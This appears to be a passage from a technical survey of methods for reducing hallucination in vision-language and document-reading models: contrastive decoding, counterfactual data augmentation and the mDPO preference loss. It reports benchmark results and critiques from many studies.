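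The plausibility constraint matters when the model samples, drawing each token at random according to its probability. In one example, LLaVA is asked about a mobile phone that is not in the picture and gives "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%, so sampling gives the wrong answer about one time in eleven. With $\beta = 0.1$ the threshold is 9.1%, so the constraint removes "Yes" and sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always answers this question correctly. A method that includes the constraint will therefore look better than plain sampling even if its contrast does nothing.

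Under sampling, the constraint alone raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 points across three models and three sets of questions, while VCD raised it by 2.0. These averages suggest that the constraint accounts for most of VCD's gain, rather than nearly all of it as Yin and colleagues conclude. VCD also raised the share of "Yes" answers in all nine cases, which may explain the rest of the gain.

The criticism does not apply equally to every kind of contrast. Chen and colleagues in *CONCOR* separated correct "Yes" answers from false ones:

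| | "Yes" when the object is present | "Yes" when it is absent | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 74.4% | 8.1% | 83.1% |
| VCD | 76.6% | 10.4% | 83.1% |
| ICD | 72.9% | 7.0% | 82.9% |
| SID | 78.3% | 8.9% | 84.7% |
| AvisC | 76.0% | 7.0% | 84.5% |

AvisC, which alters the model's internal representation of the image, detected more of the objects that were present and reported fewer that were absent. SID had the highest accuracy but also more false "Yes" answers than ordinary decoding. The methods can be compared using d′, a measure from signal detection theory that stays the same when a model merely leans more towards "Yes". From the rates in the table, d′ is 2.05 for ordinary decoding, 1.99 for VCD, 2.08 for ICD, 2.13 for SID and 2.18 for AvisC. By this measure, VCD made the model slightly worse at telling present objects from absent ones, while AvisC made it slightly better.

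Chen and colleagues also compared the scores of present and absent objects at the same point in the text, before any constraint was applied. Some methods consistently favoured the objects that were present. Others made strong corrections but introduced more errors. Increasing $\alpha$, which strengthens the contrast, helped some methods and harmed others.

### Whether the contrast detects hallucination

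Bendre and colleagues tested whether the contrast responds to hallucination. They gave 9,000 POPE questions to LLaVA-1.5 and selected its "Yes" answers, of which about 260 were hallucinations and 3,453 were correct. For each answer, they measured how far the contrast moved the balance between "Yes" and "No". A useful contrast would push the hallucinated answers away from "Yes" more than the correct ones.

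The AUC here is the probability that a random hallucinated answer gets a stronger push away from "Yes" than a random correct answer, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. VCD scored 0.523, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance, and moved 96.5% of the hallucinated answers further towards "Yes". ICD scored 0.639, but its shifts were too small to change most answers.

Part of the reason is that the altered run retains much of the evidence, and information shared by both runs largely cancels in the subtraction. Bendre and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity and found that they could often detect whether an object was present even in the run with the noised image. ICD leaves the image unchanged, so its second run retains almost all of the evidence.

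SID's AUC of 0.691 is harder to dismiss. On average, SID moved hallucinated answers towards "Yes" by 1.61 units of log-odds and correct ones by 3.11. Subtracting a constant between these two values from every shift would make the average shift go the right way for each group. Bendre and colleagues consider the relationship too weak to be useful, because hallucination explained less than 3% of the variation in SID's shifts. That percentage is low partly because only 7% of the answers were hallucinated. If the groups were equal in size and the shifts normally distributed, the same AUC would correspond to about 11%.

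In another test, Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrast with one fixed number for all 9,000 questions. The best number gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding, and beat all three contrastive methods. They chose the number using the same questions, which slightly inflates its accuracy, but a single number cannot contain information about any particular image.

A bias towards answering "Yes" or "No" can't affect captions, so they allow a different test. The table gives CHAIR$_s$, here the percentage of captions that mention an invented object, for 500 photographs. VCD and SID used sampling with the constraint at $\beta = 0.1$.

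| | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding did best on every model. Removing the contrast from VCD, leaving only its constraint, also reduced hallucination on every model, so the contrast was making hallucination worse. SID beat the constraint alone only on LLaVA. Yin and colleagues similarly found that, under greedy decoding, VCD raised the share of LLaVA's captions with an invented object from 21.6% to 25.4%.

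Bendre and colleagues then replaced the contrast with random Gaussian noise of the same average size and spread. On LLaVA, replacing VCD's contrast with noise gave 51.4%, compared with 57.2% for VCD itself. For SID, the figures were 51.5% with noise and 51.8% with the contrast. In both cases, the contrast therefore contributed nothing beyond what random noise could provide.

These experiments cover three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the analysis of the yes-or-no answers covers only one. That analysis also leaves out questions the model answered "No", so it cannot show whether a contrast helps a model notice objects it had missed. The case against VCD as a remedy for hallucination is strong, but the evidence on SID is more mixed, and Bendre and colleagues did not test AvisC.

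### Documents instead of images

Neither explanation for the POPE gains accounts for the early results with documents. Shi and colleagues used greedy decoding both with and without the contrast on NQ-Swap, so a change from sampling to greedy decoding cannot have caused the rise from 9.6% to 37.7%. A shift towards "Yes" cannot have caused it either, because the answers are names.

Their summarization results are less certain because they used sampling. If the scores without the article are nearly equal for all plausible tokens, the formula multiplies the logits computed with the article by $1 + \alpha$. This makes the most likely tokens even more likely and brings sampling closer to greedy decoding, even without a plausibility constraint.

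NQ-Swap also favours context-aware decoding, because following the document is always correct. Later studies tested the method on a wider range of documents, where it mostly did worse than ordinary greedy decoding. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, tested three newer models on ten sets of questions, with GPT-4o-mini judging the answers. For all three models, context-aware decoding beat greedy decoding with the document on NQ-Swap and lost on the other nine sets. For Llama-3.1-8B, it raised accuracy on NQ-Swap from 62.2% to 64.0%, but lowered it from 79.2% to 65.7% on ordinary questions from the same source.

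The choice of metric can hide such losses. Exact match requires an answer to use the same words as the reference. On questions that combine several supporting passages, context-aware decoding raised Llama-3.1-8B's exact-match score from 43.4% to 53.6%, while its score from the GPT-4o-mini judge fell from 86.4% to 80.0%. The contrast probably brought the wording closer to the reference without making the answers more accurate.

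In *ECD*, Sui, Xu and colleagues (2026) used passages from a search system; such passages may be irrelevant or wrong. Averaged over four sets of questions, LLaMA-2-7B scored 37.8% without a passage, 45.0% with one, and 41.5% with context-aware decoding, so the contrast removed about half of the gain from the passage. Two other models showed smaller losses. *Relevance-aware Multi-context Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-augmented Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports that a fixed contrast with one passage works well when the search results are good and gets much worse as their quality falls.

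Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, explain why. Context-aware decoding gives each token a score proportional to

$$p_{\text{without}}^{\,1-\tau}\; p_{\text{with}}^{\,\tau}, \qquad \tau = 1 + \alpha$$

where the two probabilities are those without and with the document. A value of $\tau$ between 0 and 1 is a compromise between memory and document. A value above 1 goes further than the document itself and penalizes whatever the model remembers.

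Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 80% from memory, but only 20% after reading a document that contains a wrong answer. In both cases, the remaining probability goes to that wrong answer. With $\alpha = 1$, the probability of the correct answer drops to about 1.5%. The formula has no term that distinguishes this case from the example of Argentina's World Cups, where the document was right and the model's memory was out of date.

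For text, the contrast makes the model follow the document more closely, as intended. Whether this improves the answers depends on the document and on whether the model was using it too little before. Early models often were, but newer ones usually follow a helpful document without the contrast, which leaves less to correct.

### Costs and repairs

Contrastive decoding runs the model twice for every token. In *ClearSight*, Yin and colleagues measured how much VCD slows generation. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the time per question on ScienceQA, a test of multiple-choice science questions, rose from 0.141 to 0.293 seconds. The time per caption on NoCaps, a captioning test with unfamiliar objects, rose from 0.456 to 1.086 seconds. Contrastive decoding also needs the model's logits, which many commercial services do not provide.

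Quality also fell, with accuracy on ScienceQA dropping from 68.0% to 64.5% and the CIDEr score on NoCaps from 78.7 to 65.7. Yin and colleagues argue that suppressing the prior does damage because the prior also helps the model write coherently and guess sensibly. The loss varies with the set-up. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, VCD lowered the NoCaps score only from 83.8 to 81.2.

Several repairs make the contrast conditional. Tao and Agrawal's method, No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding, chooses among three options for each token:

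- If the probabilities with and without the document are similar, and the model is confident without it, the method uses the scores without the document.
- Otherwise, if the model has a clear enough favourite with the document, the method uses the ordinary scores with the document.
- If neither condition holds, it uses a contrast.

In one of their examples, the question is who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model answers "Michael Gambon" from memory, which matches the document. Because memory and document agree, the contrast does little to favor the correct name, and context-aware decoding changes the answer to "Richard Harris", the first actor. The new method keeps the correct answer.

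The repair avoids most of the harm that context-aware decoding does, but it improves much less on ordinary reading. With Llama-3.1-8B, it beat ordinary reading by an average of 1.2 points across the ten sets, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. It used the contrast for only 1 to 2% of tokens, and removing the contrast changed accuracy by no more than one point in a small test. Nearly all of the benefit came from deciding when to read the document and when to rely on memory.

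Other fixes also reduce the role of the contrast. Sui and colleagues blend the model's scores with and without the passage, using a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how uncertain the model is in each case. The blended scores therefore never go past those the model gives with the passage. This method raised LLaMA-2-7B's average from 45.0% with ordinary reading to 49.8%. Jiang and colleagues strengthen the document's influence only when it makes the model more confident. When the model's memory was right and the document was wrong, exact-match scores rose from below 6% to between 16 and 33%. Most of those answers were still wrong, since a false document can also make a model more confident.

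*Decoupling Contrastive Decoding* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) kept the formula and improved the altered image. The researchers made a second copy of the layer that passes image features to the language model and trained it on hallucinated responses, so that its output would cause realistic hallucinations. On MM-Vet, a test with open-ended questions about images, LLaVA-1.5 scored 23.7 with ordinary decoding, 24.4 with a noised image as the contrast, 25.1 with a random other image and 29.4 with the learned one. With three other training sets, the learned version scored only 25.1 to 26.1. The noised image also lowered the score on a general test of image understanding from 58.6 to 57.0, while the learned one left it unchanged. These results suggest that VCD's weakness is partly due to a poor choice of altered input.

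### What the critique means for training

Much of the critique concerns features that training methods lack. A model trained with the conditional preference loss answers in a single run from the true input alone, without a plausibility constraint. Any assurance of truth comes from the choice of the preferred response, so VCD's AUC of 0.523 is not direct evidence against such training.

The problems with the altered image also affect training. Suppose a training example asks whether there is a chair in a picture without one, and the altered image is pure noise. The right answer is "No", but the model also answers "No" for the noise. It can lower the conditional preference loss by learning to answer "Yes" for noise, without learning anything about chairs. If it then answers "Yes" more often for ordinary photographs too, its POPE score may rise for the same reason as VCD's. Tests of trained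 models therefore need placebo controls as well.

The critique applies more strongly to training that rewards the contrast without a labelled answer. If a reinforcement learning method rewards a model for whatever its own responses gain from the true input, it relies on the contrast alone to separate accurate responses from hallucinated ones. In Bendre and colleagues' test, the contrast with a noised image barely separated them.

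## Supervised training on edited examples

Counterfactual data augmentation is the simplest way to train with altered inputs. Someone edits the evidence in a training example, writes the answer that is now correct, and trains the model on both versions with ordinary cross-entropy. Because every input has a labelled answer, the loss does not need to contrast the two inputs to separate accurate responses from hallucinated ones.

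### What a minimal pair rules out

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in one relevant detail and therefore have different correct answers. Suppose one photograph shows a yellow banana, an edited copy shows the same banana in green, and the question for both is "What colour is the banana?" A model that ignores the picture must give the same answer twice, so it gets at least one wrong. On a dataset made entirely of such pairs, its accuracy cannot exceed 50%, regardless of its prior knowledge.

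The loss changes accordingly. If the model gives "yellow" a probability of $p$ and "green" $1-p$ whichever picture it receives, its average loss on the pair is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln p - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-p)$$

This loss is lowest at $p = 0.5$, where it is ln 2, or about 0.693. In the earlier collection, where 95 of every 100 bananas were yellow, a model that ignored the images had a loss of only 0.20. Pairing therefore more than triples the amount by which the model can reduce its loss by using the images.

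Training on pairs also raises the input contrast indirectly. If the model learns to give the right colour a probability of 0.9 for each picture, it gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9 for one picture and 0.1 for the other, a contrast of 2.20. Cross-entropy needs no anchor term, because it always rises when the correct answer becomes less likely.

However, this argument proves only that the model must use something that differs between the two pictures, which may not be the colour of the banana. If the editing software leaves a faint outline around every banana it turns green, the outline predicts the answer as well as the colour does.

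### Finding or writing the other half of a pair

In *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016), Goyal, Khot and colleagues considered such fine editing of real photographs impossible, so they searched for a second photograph instead. They started from the VQA dataset, in which "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%.

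For each question, a crowd worker saw the 24 photographs most similar to the original and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new photograph. The resulting dataset had about 1.1 million image–question pairs, almost twice as many as the original dataset.

The balance is incomplete. Workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions, and Goyal and colleagues give "What color is the banana?" as an example. Searching fails most often where the prior is strongest, because counterexamples are rarest there. In about 9% of cases, the most common answer for the new photograph was the same as for the original.

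The table gives accuracy for a model that received only the question and for two leading systems of the time, HieCoAtt and MCB.

| Training data | Original | Original | Balanced, same size | Balanced, full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | Original | Balanced | Balanced | Balanced |
| Question only | 48.2% | 41.4% | 41.5% | 43.0% |
| HieCoAtt | 57.1% | 50.3% | 51.9% | 54.6% |
| MCB | 60.4% | 54.2% | 56.1% | 59.1% |

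With the size of the training set held constant, balancing the data raised the accuracy of the two image models by 1.6 and 1.9 points and that of the question-only model by almost nothing, so the gain came from the images. The gain was small, and the larger one in the last column is partly due to training on twice as much data. With the same amount of data, MCB improved on yes-or-no questions (from 70.4% to 74.9%) and questions about numbers, but its accuracy on all other questions fell from 47.9% to 47.4%.

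Pairs also allow a stricter test, in which the model must answer correctly for both photographs. HieCoAtt passed on 13.5% of pairs after training on the original data and on 17.7% after training on the balanced data. It still gave the same answer for both photographs in 49.4% of pairs, down from 59.9%.

Text is easier to edit than photographs. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while keeping them coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

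A small recurrent network trained on 1,707 original reviews classified 79.3% of original test reviews correctly but only 55.7% of edited ones. Doubling the training set with more original reviews raised accuracy on edited reviews to 59.6%, while doubling it with the edited versions raised it to 92.0%. Simpler linear models trained only on the original reviews gave weight to words such as "romantic" and "horror", which indicate a film's genre more than its quality. The workers who edited the reviews didn't change these words, so in the combined data they appeared equally often with both labels.

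The benefit extended to unedited reviews and posts. Kaushik and colleagues compared five kinds of model on texts from Amazon, Twitter and Yelp, and training on the edited data worked better than training on the same amount of original data in 14 of 15 comparisons. For BERT, an early pretrained language model, accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp, but its accuracy on the original kind of film review fell from 90.2% to 88.5%.

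Kaushik and colleagues also edited items for natural language inference, in which a model classifies whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The items came from SNLI, a large dataset in which the hypothesis alone is often enough to predict the label. Workers rewrote each premise so that the correct label for the same hypothesis changed. A model given only the hypotheses scored 60.2% after training on 8,300 original items, but 44.0% after training on an equally large mixture of original and edited ones. For BERT, which received both sentences, training on the mixture raised accuracy on edited premises from 44.6% to 64.6% and lowered it on original items from 77.8% to 73.5%.

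The edits left traces that let BERT tell edited reviews from original ones with 77.3% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Positive and negative reviews are equally common in both groups, so knowing that a review was edited does not by itself reveal its label. But a model could combine signs of editing with the review's words and learn, for instance, that "horror" means a negative review unless the text looks edited.

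### Swapping names in passages

When the evidence is a document, a program can make the edit. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions whose answer is a name, date or number and replaced every mention of that answer in the passage with a random answer of the same type from elsewhere in the dataset. For example, they changed a passage saying that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917 to say that it declared war on Taiwan, so the correct answer to "Who did US fight in world war 1?" became "Taiwan". Human graders found 84% of the replacements grammatical, compared with 98% of the original answers.

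To measure context-ignoring, Longpre and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly with the unaltered passage and gave it the altered one. If $p_o$ is the share of cases in which it kept the original answer and $p_s$ the share in which it gave the substitute, the memorization ratio is

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

For questions resembling the training data, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. The ratio leaves out replies that match neither answer, so a low value does not mean that a model uses the passage correctly. For example, a model that could only copy spans from the passage had a ratio near zero but still gave a third answer at least 15% of the time.

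Longpre and colleagues then added altered passages to the training data, enlarging it by a quarter. On test questions whose answers also occurred in training, the memorization ratio fell from 27.1% to 1.9%. Accuracy with unaltered passages rose from 32.9% to 40.0% on questions with new answers and from 21.4% to 25.8% on questions about news articles. It fell from about 71% to 65% on the training questions, where memorized answers had helped. The gain on news articles is the most persuasive of these results because the articles had no swapped names and came from a source absent from training.

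A passage may also contain no answer. *DisentQA* (Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues, 2022) therefore trained an 11-billion-parameter model on four versions of each question: with the original passage, the passage with a name swapped, no passage, and a random passage. For the last two, the correct output was "unanswerable". The table gives the percentage of correct outputs for different combinations.

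| Training examples | Original passage | Swapped name | Random passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 79.3 | 66.8 | – |
| Original and swapped | 80.7 | 79.6 | – |
| Original, empty and random | 80.8 | 69.3 | 27.7 |
| All four | 78.3 | 85.0 | 99.3 |

The two kinds of added example reinforce each other. Without swapped names, the model mostly failed to recognize random passages as useless, even though it had trained on thousands of them. Aharoni and colleagues examined these failures in a version that gave one answer from the passage and another from memory, and found that the two answers were always the same. The model had learned to give its remembered answer as the passage's answer, which works as long as the passages in training never contradict memory.

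The version trained on everything gave one answer from the passage and a different one from memory for 82% of the swapped passages. That figure makes its memory look better than it was. With no passage, its answer from memory was right for 31.1% of questions, but for only 7.4% of those whose answers had not appeared during fine-tuning.

In the table, the fully trained model scored higher on swapped passages (85.0%) than on the originals (78.3%), although the questions were the same. Aharoni and colleagues suspect that the model could recognize the swapped text as slightly unnatural, like the outline around the green banana. A name that doesn't fit its surroundings is easy to find, and in these data it is always the right answer.

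Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, handled useless passages differently. In their method, knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT), the model should fall back on its memory instead of abstaining. If $M$ is the pretrained model, $q$ the question and $c$ the passage, the target for the fine-tuned model $M'$ is

$$M'(c, q) = \begin{cases} \text{the answer in } c & \text{if } c \text{ implies an answer} \\ M(q) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

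In KAFT, another language model invents plausible false answers, which are written into the passages. On questions that all the pretrained models in the study could answer from memory, KAFT made the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM follow a contradicting passage 24 times as often as ordinary fine-tuning did. It also made the model 6 times as good at not taking answers from irrelevant passages.

Training on false passages hardly taught the models falsehoods. When Li and colleagues asked their models the training questions without a passage, the share of replies matching the invented answers rose from 6.1% to 7.2% in the worst case and from 0.6% to 0.7% for the largest PaLM.

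Much of the improvement came without edited passages. Ordinary datasets often pair a question and its correct answer with a retrieved passage that lacks the answer, which teaches the model to answer from memory. After training on such data, a T5 model with about 11 billion parameters followed only 37% of the contradicting passages. Removing the edited passages from KAFT but keeping its stricter matching of passages to answers gave 54%, and also dropping the dataset with the least reliable passages gave 69%. For a 62-billion-parameter PaLM, the figures were 15%, 33% and 52%. Longpre and colleagues had similarly found that worse retrieval during training led to more memorization.

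### Edited examples against fresh ones

These results mostly measure what the edits were designed to change, often on test items that the same procedure produced. A harder test is whether training on an edited example helps more than training on a new, unedited one.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) ran this test with Kaushik and colleagues' inference items in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, separately on three datasets: 1,700 original items, those items plus their edited versions (8,300 in all), and 8,300 unedited items from SNLI. They then tested each model on MNLI, which has the same task but uses text from ten other sources.

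Adding the edited items to the 1,700 originals improved results, but the edited dataset did no better than the unedited one of equal size, based on the median of 20 training runs. The edited dataset was less varied, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the unedited one. Huang and colleagues suggest that the improvement over the 1,700 originals may come simply from more varied wording, which any new examples would provide.

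RoBERTa did worse on one test after training on the edited dataset than after training on either of the others, including the 1,700 originals alone. The test adds "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, which doesn't change the correct label. But negative words like "not" tend to go with contradiction in SNLI, so a model that relies on this association will fail.

Huang and colleagues also cite a reading comprehension study by Khashabi and others, which found that edited questions offered little benefit at equal dataset size and cost. Writing an edit seemed to take about as long as writing a new example, so they saw no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data. They still recommend edits for testing, where a minimal pair can expose a specific weakness.

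Their finding is compatible with the sentiment results, where Kaushik and colleagues also matched the amount of data and the edits helped on unfamiliar sources. The results differ because of the task and perhaps the model, which calls for an explanation of when edits work.

### Which features an edit covers

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, attribute the mixed results to what the edits leave unchanged. In their example, a premise about a lady with two children who are eating a pizza entails the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something." Replacing "eating" with "drinking" produces a contradiction.

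A simple word-counting model trained on just this pair gives weight only to the verbs, because every other word appears once with each label. It therefore ignores "two" and misses the contradiction if the hypothesis says "three children" instead. A model trained on varied, unedited examples might have learned to compare numbers.

Joshi and He turn this into a general argument with a linear model:

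1. Each example has a label $y$, either 1 or −1, and two groups of features. Robust features have an average of $y\mu_r$ everywhere. Spurious features have an average of $y\mu_s$ in the training data, but their relation to the label can change elsewhere.
2. Least-squares training on unedited data gives weight to both groups, because both predict the label.
3. A complete edit reverses the label and moves all the robust features to values typical of the new label. The spurious features keep their values, so they are now equally common with both labels and get a weight of zero. This is the ideal result.
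4. An incomplete edit moves only some of the robust features. The others keep their values while the label reverses, so they also become equally common with both labels. The model discards them just as it discards the spurious ones.

Whether this does more harm than good depends on how much the edits cover. Suppose that all features have unit variance for a given label and that $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ both have length 1. Let $a$ be the squared length of the edited part of $\mu_r$, which is the share of the robust signal that the edits cover. Joshi and He measure error as the average squared difference from the ideal model's predictions, on data where the spurious features carry no information. Working this out gives

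$$\text{error without edits} = \frac{1}{6}, \qquad \text{error with incomplete edits} = \frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}$$

The edits therefore do harm when $a$ is below 0.5. Joshi and He put the threshold at about 0.767, but their model as defined gives 0.5. The qualitative conclusion is the same with either threshold. Edits that cover 30% of the signal raise the error from 0.17 to 0.27, while edits that cover 80% lower it to 0.06.

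To test the argument on real data, they sorted the edits of inference items by type, such as replacing a word, inserting one or changing a number. They trained RoBERTa on 700 items and edited versions of those items, using one type of edit at a time, and compared it with a model trained on 1,400 unedited items. Training on insertions raised accuracy on other insertions from 74.9% to 79.3%, but lowered it from 75.2% to 67.8% on word replacements and from 69.3% to 55.0% on edits that involved negation. When the training and test edits differed in type, training on edited data gave higher accuracy in only 4 of 15 combinations.

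Results were better for yes-or-no questions about passages, where the edited data did better in 10 of 12 such combinations. Joshi and He emphasize the exceptions, but training on one type of edit evidently can help with others. Training on word or phrase replacements, a broad category that affects many features, transferred best.

The results matched the argument's prediction that variety would matter more than quantity. With the dataset fixed at 1,400 items, adding more types of edit improved accuracy on MNLI. Adding more edited items helped less and less, and beyond about 2,000 items the unedited data did better. Stronger pretraining also reduced the benefit. The edits changed BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 59.7% to 60.2%, within the variation between runs, and RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%.

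Narrow edits can also deepen a bias already in the data. A worker who needs to turn an entailment into a contradiction can insert "not". Among hypotheses with a negative word, the share of contradictions was even higher in the edited inference data than in the originals. On the test with "and false is not true", accuracy was 57.5% after training on unedited data but 49.6% after training on edited data, which explains the harm that Huang and colleagues observed. Hypotheses that share more than 90% of their words with the premise were also more strongly associated with entailment in the edited data.

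This also helps explain why name swaps work so well for reading passages. There the model is meant to depend on one thing, the answer stated in the passage, and every swap changes that answer. Inference depends on verbs, numbers, negation and much else, so no single kind of edit can cover it. Even for passages, swaps cover only answers that are names, dates or numbers, as Aharoni and colleagues acknowledge.

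### Edits made by models

Recent work has largely answered the objection that edited examples cost too much. Kaushik and colleagues spent $10,778, or about 94 cents for each edited example they kept. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) reports using GPT-4o to invent 29,000 false answers with supporting passages for $77.83, or about a quarter of a cent each, after discarding incoherent ones.

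Photographs can now be edited too. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) takes a multiple-choice question about an image and changes one object or attribute so that a wrong option becomes the right one. The edits succeeded for 4,396 of 5,079 images and cost 643 yuan in total. But image generators have their own priors. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that unambiguous pictures that defy expectation are hard to produce. This is consistent with generators favouring familiar colours and shapes, though some pictures were rejected merely for being unclear or of poor quality. A generator may therefore also have trouble drawing the green banana that crowd workers could not find.

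A model may repeat the same kinds of edit, as crowd workers do, so low-cost edits can still lack coverage. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) addressed this by letting a model rewrite reviews more freely instead of making minimal edits. Training on these more varied rewrites improved sentiment classification on both familiar and unfamiliar sources, and in some settings worked better than training on human edits. *DreamRealm* (2026) uses the hallucinations of the model being trained to decide what to edit in an image, so that the pairs cover the details this model gets wrong. It also describes MED, which fine-tunes on minimally edited image pairs with descriptions of how they differ; other methods use such pairs in a preference loss.

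The reported results are mostly positive. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023) found that training on 20,892 edited image–caption examples made models better at matching images to captions, even on data like the originals, where earlier text edits had sometimes lowered accuracy. *CF-VLM* (2025) fine-tuned a small image–text model and got the best results with four edited images per original; using more gave weaker results. For text, *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports that edits written by language models generally made topic classifiers more robust, and that edits in several languages helped more than edits in English alone.

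Automatic editing brings a new risk of wrong labels. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) reports substantial gains in performance and robustness from edits that a language model refines over several rounds. But it counts an edit as successful when a model's prediction changes, which can happen even if the correct answer stays the same. *Macro* (2026) similarly keeps an edit only if a model assigns it the intended label. This filter keeps mislabelled edits when the model predicts the same wrong label, and discards correctly labelled edits that the model misclassifies, which are the most useful for training it.

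The case for including some counterfactual data when training language models that read documents has grown stronger. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning a model on questions whose answers it already knows makes it rely more on memory, and adds passages that contradict memory to offset this. But counterfactual data can also cause the opposite error. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), a model had to accept a counterfactual premise and combine it with remembered facts. Fine-tuning on such examples quickly taught it to rely too heavily on the context and neglect what it knew. Mixing counterfactual examples into pretraining instead, by altering 20% of the links in a synthetic network of facts, gave good accuracy whether or not the premise mattered to the question.

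## Preference training with corrupted images

Training on corrupted photographs doesn't require someone to supply and check new correct answers, as training on edited photographs does. If cropping or noise hides whatever an answer describes, that answer should become less likely, and the conditional preference loss trains a model to behave this way. mDPO applied this loss to vision-language models in 2024, after an experiment suggested that ordinary DPO barely uses the images in its training data.

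### DPO without the images

Wang and colleagues used DPO to train two copies of Bunny-v1.0-3B, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 preference pairs from Silkie, a dataset in which GPT-4V scored the answers of 12 vision-language models. One copy trained on the complete pairs and the other on the same pairs with every image removed. On MMHalBench, the copy trained without images scored about as well as the other, or slightly better.

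This could mean that DPO makes little use of the images, or that little in the preference pairs requires them. A model can learn to prefer careful, well-organized answers without seeing any images. DPO with images also raised Bunny's score only from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6, so there was little improvement to attribute to the images. Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss rather than the data. Their later results support this, because the same pairs helped much more once the loss also compared images.

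*Modality-Fair Preference Optimization for Trustworthy MLLM Alignment* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in a model that had already had preference training on responses alone. On a sample of 100 images, the model's performance differed by only 9% between the clean images and heavily noised copies.

### The mDPO recipe

Each training example has a photograph, a question, a preferred response and a rejected one. mDPO then works as follows:

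1. Make a cropped copy of the photograph. Wang and colleagues describe the crop as 0–20% of the image, without making clear whether it keeps that share or removes it.
2. Compute the log-probability of the preferred response with the photograph, of the rejected response with the photograph, and of the preferred response with the cropped copy. Do this for both the model in training and the reference model.
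3. Add up the DPO loss, the conditional preference loss and the anchor term.
4. Update the model to lower the sum.

Training made three passes through the 10,000 pairs in batches of 32, or about 940 updates. It used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights without changing the original ones. Wang and colleagues gave the DPO baseline the same pairs and settings, so the two methods differ only in their losses. They also tested LLaVA-1.5-7B.

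| | MMHalBench score (of 6) | Object HalBench CHAIR$_s$ | AMBER hallucination rate | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B | 2.11 | 43.0% | 64.9% | 75.6% |
| with DPO | 2.28 | 44.3% | 58.9% | 74.1% |
| with mDPO | 2.96 | 27.0% | 37.7% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.19 | 54.7% | 34.7% | 51.8% |
| with DPO | 2.14 | 49.0% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| with mDPO | 2.39 | 35.7% | 24.5% | 52.4% |

mDPO hallucinated less than DPO on every benchmark, for both models. The gains in free descriptions are large. On MMHalBench, LLaVA's gain is much less certain: the share of answers with a hallucination was 57% before training, 65% after DPO and 54% after mDPO. On 96 questions, the improvement over the untrained model amounts to about three answers.

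For Bunny, the biggest change was on questions with a false premise, such as a question about an object that the picture does not contain. The score on these questions was 0.83 before training, 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. They are only one of eight categories, with about twelve questions, but account for roughly half of mDPO's overall lead over DPO. Five of the other seven categories also improved relative to DPO, which suggests that the model did not just learn to dispute whatever a question assumes. That habit would raise its score on false-premise questions but lower its scores elsewhere. Scores on questions about attributes such as colour fell from 3.92 before training to 3.25 with DPO and 3.08 with mDPO. With so few questions per category, that fall may be chance, but a model that invents fewer objects does not necessarily perceive attributes better.

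Experts also compared the two trained versions of Bunny on MMHalBench and judged mDPO's answer to be as good or better in 89% of cases. Adding training pairs improved mDPO's results but did not consistently improve DPO's.

### What each loss contributes

Wang and colleagues repeated Bunny's training with parts of the loss removed. Adding only the anchor term to DPO raised the MMHalBench score from 2.28 to 2.36 and lowered CHAIR$_s$ from 44.3% to 40.3%. Adding only the conditional preference loss gave 2.50 and 34.3%. Adding both gave 2.96 and 27.0%, a larger improvement on each metric than the sum of the separate gains.

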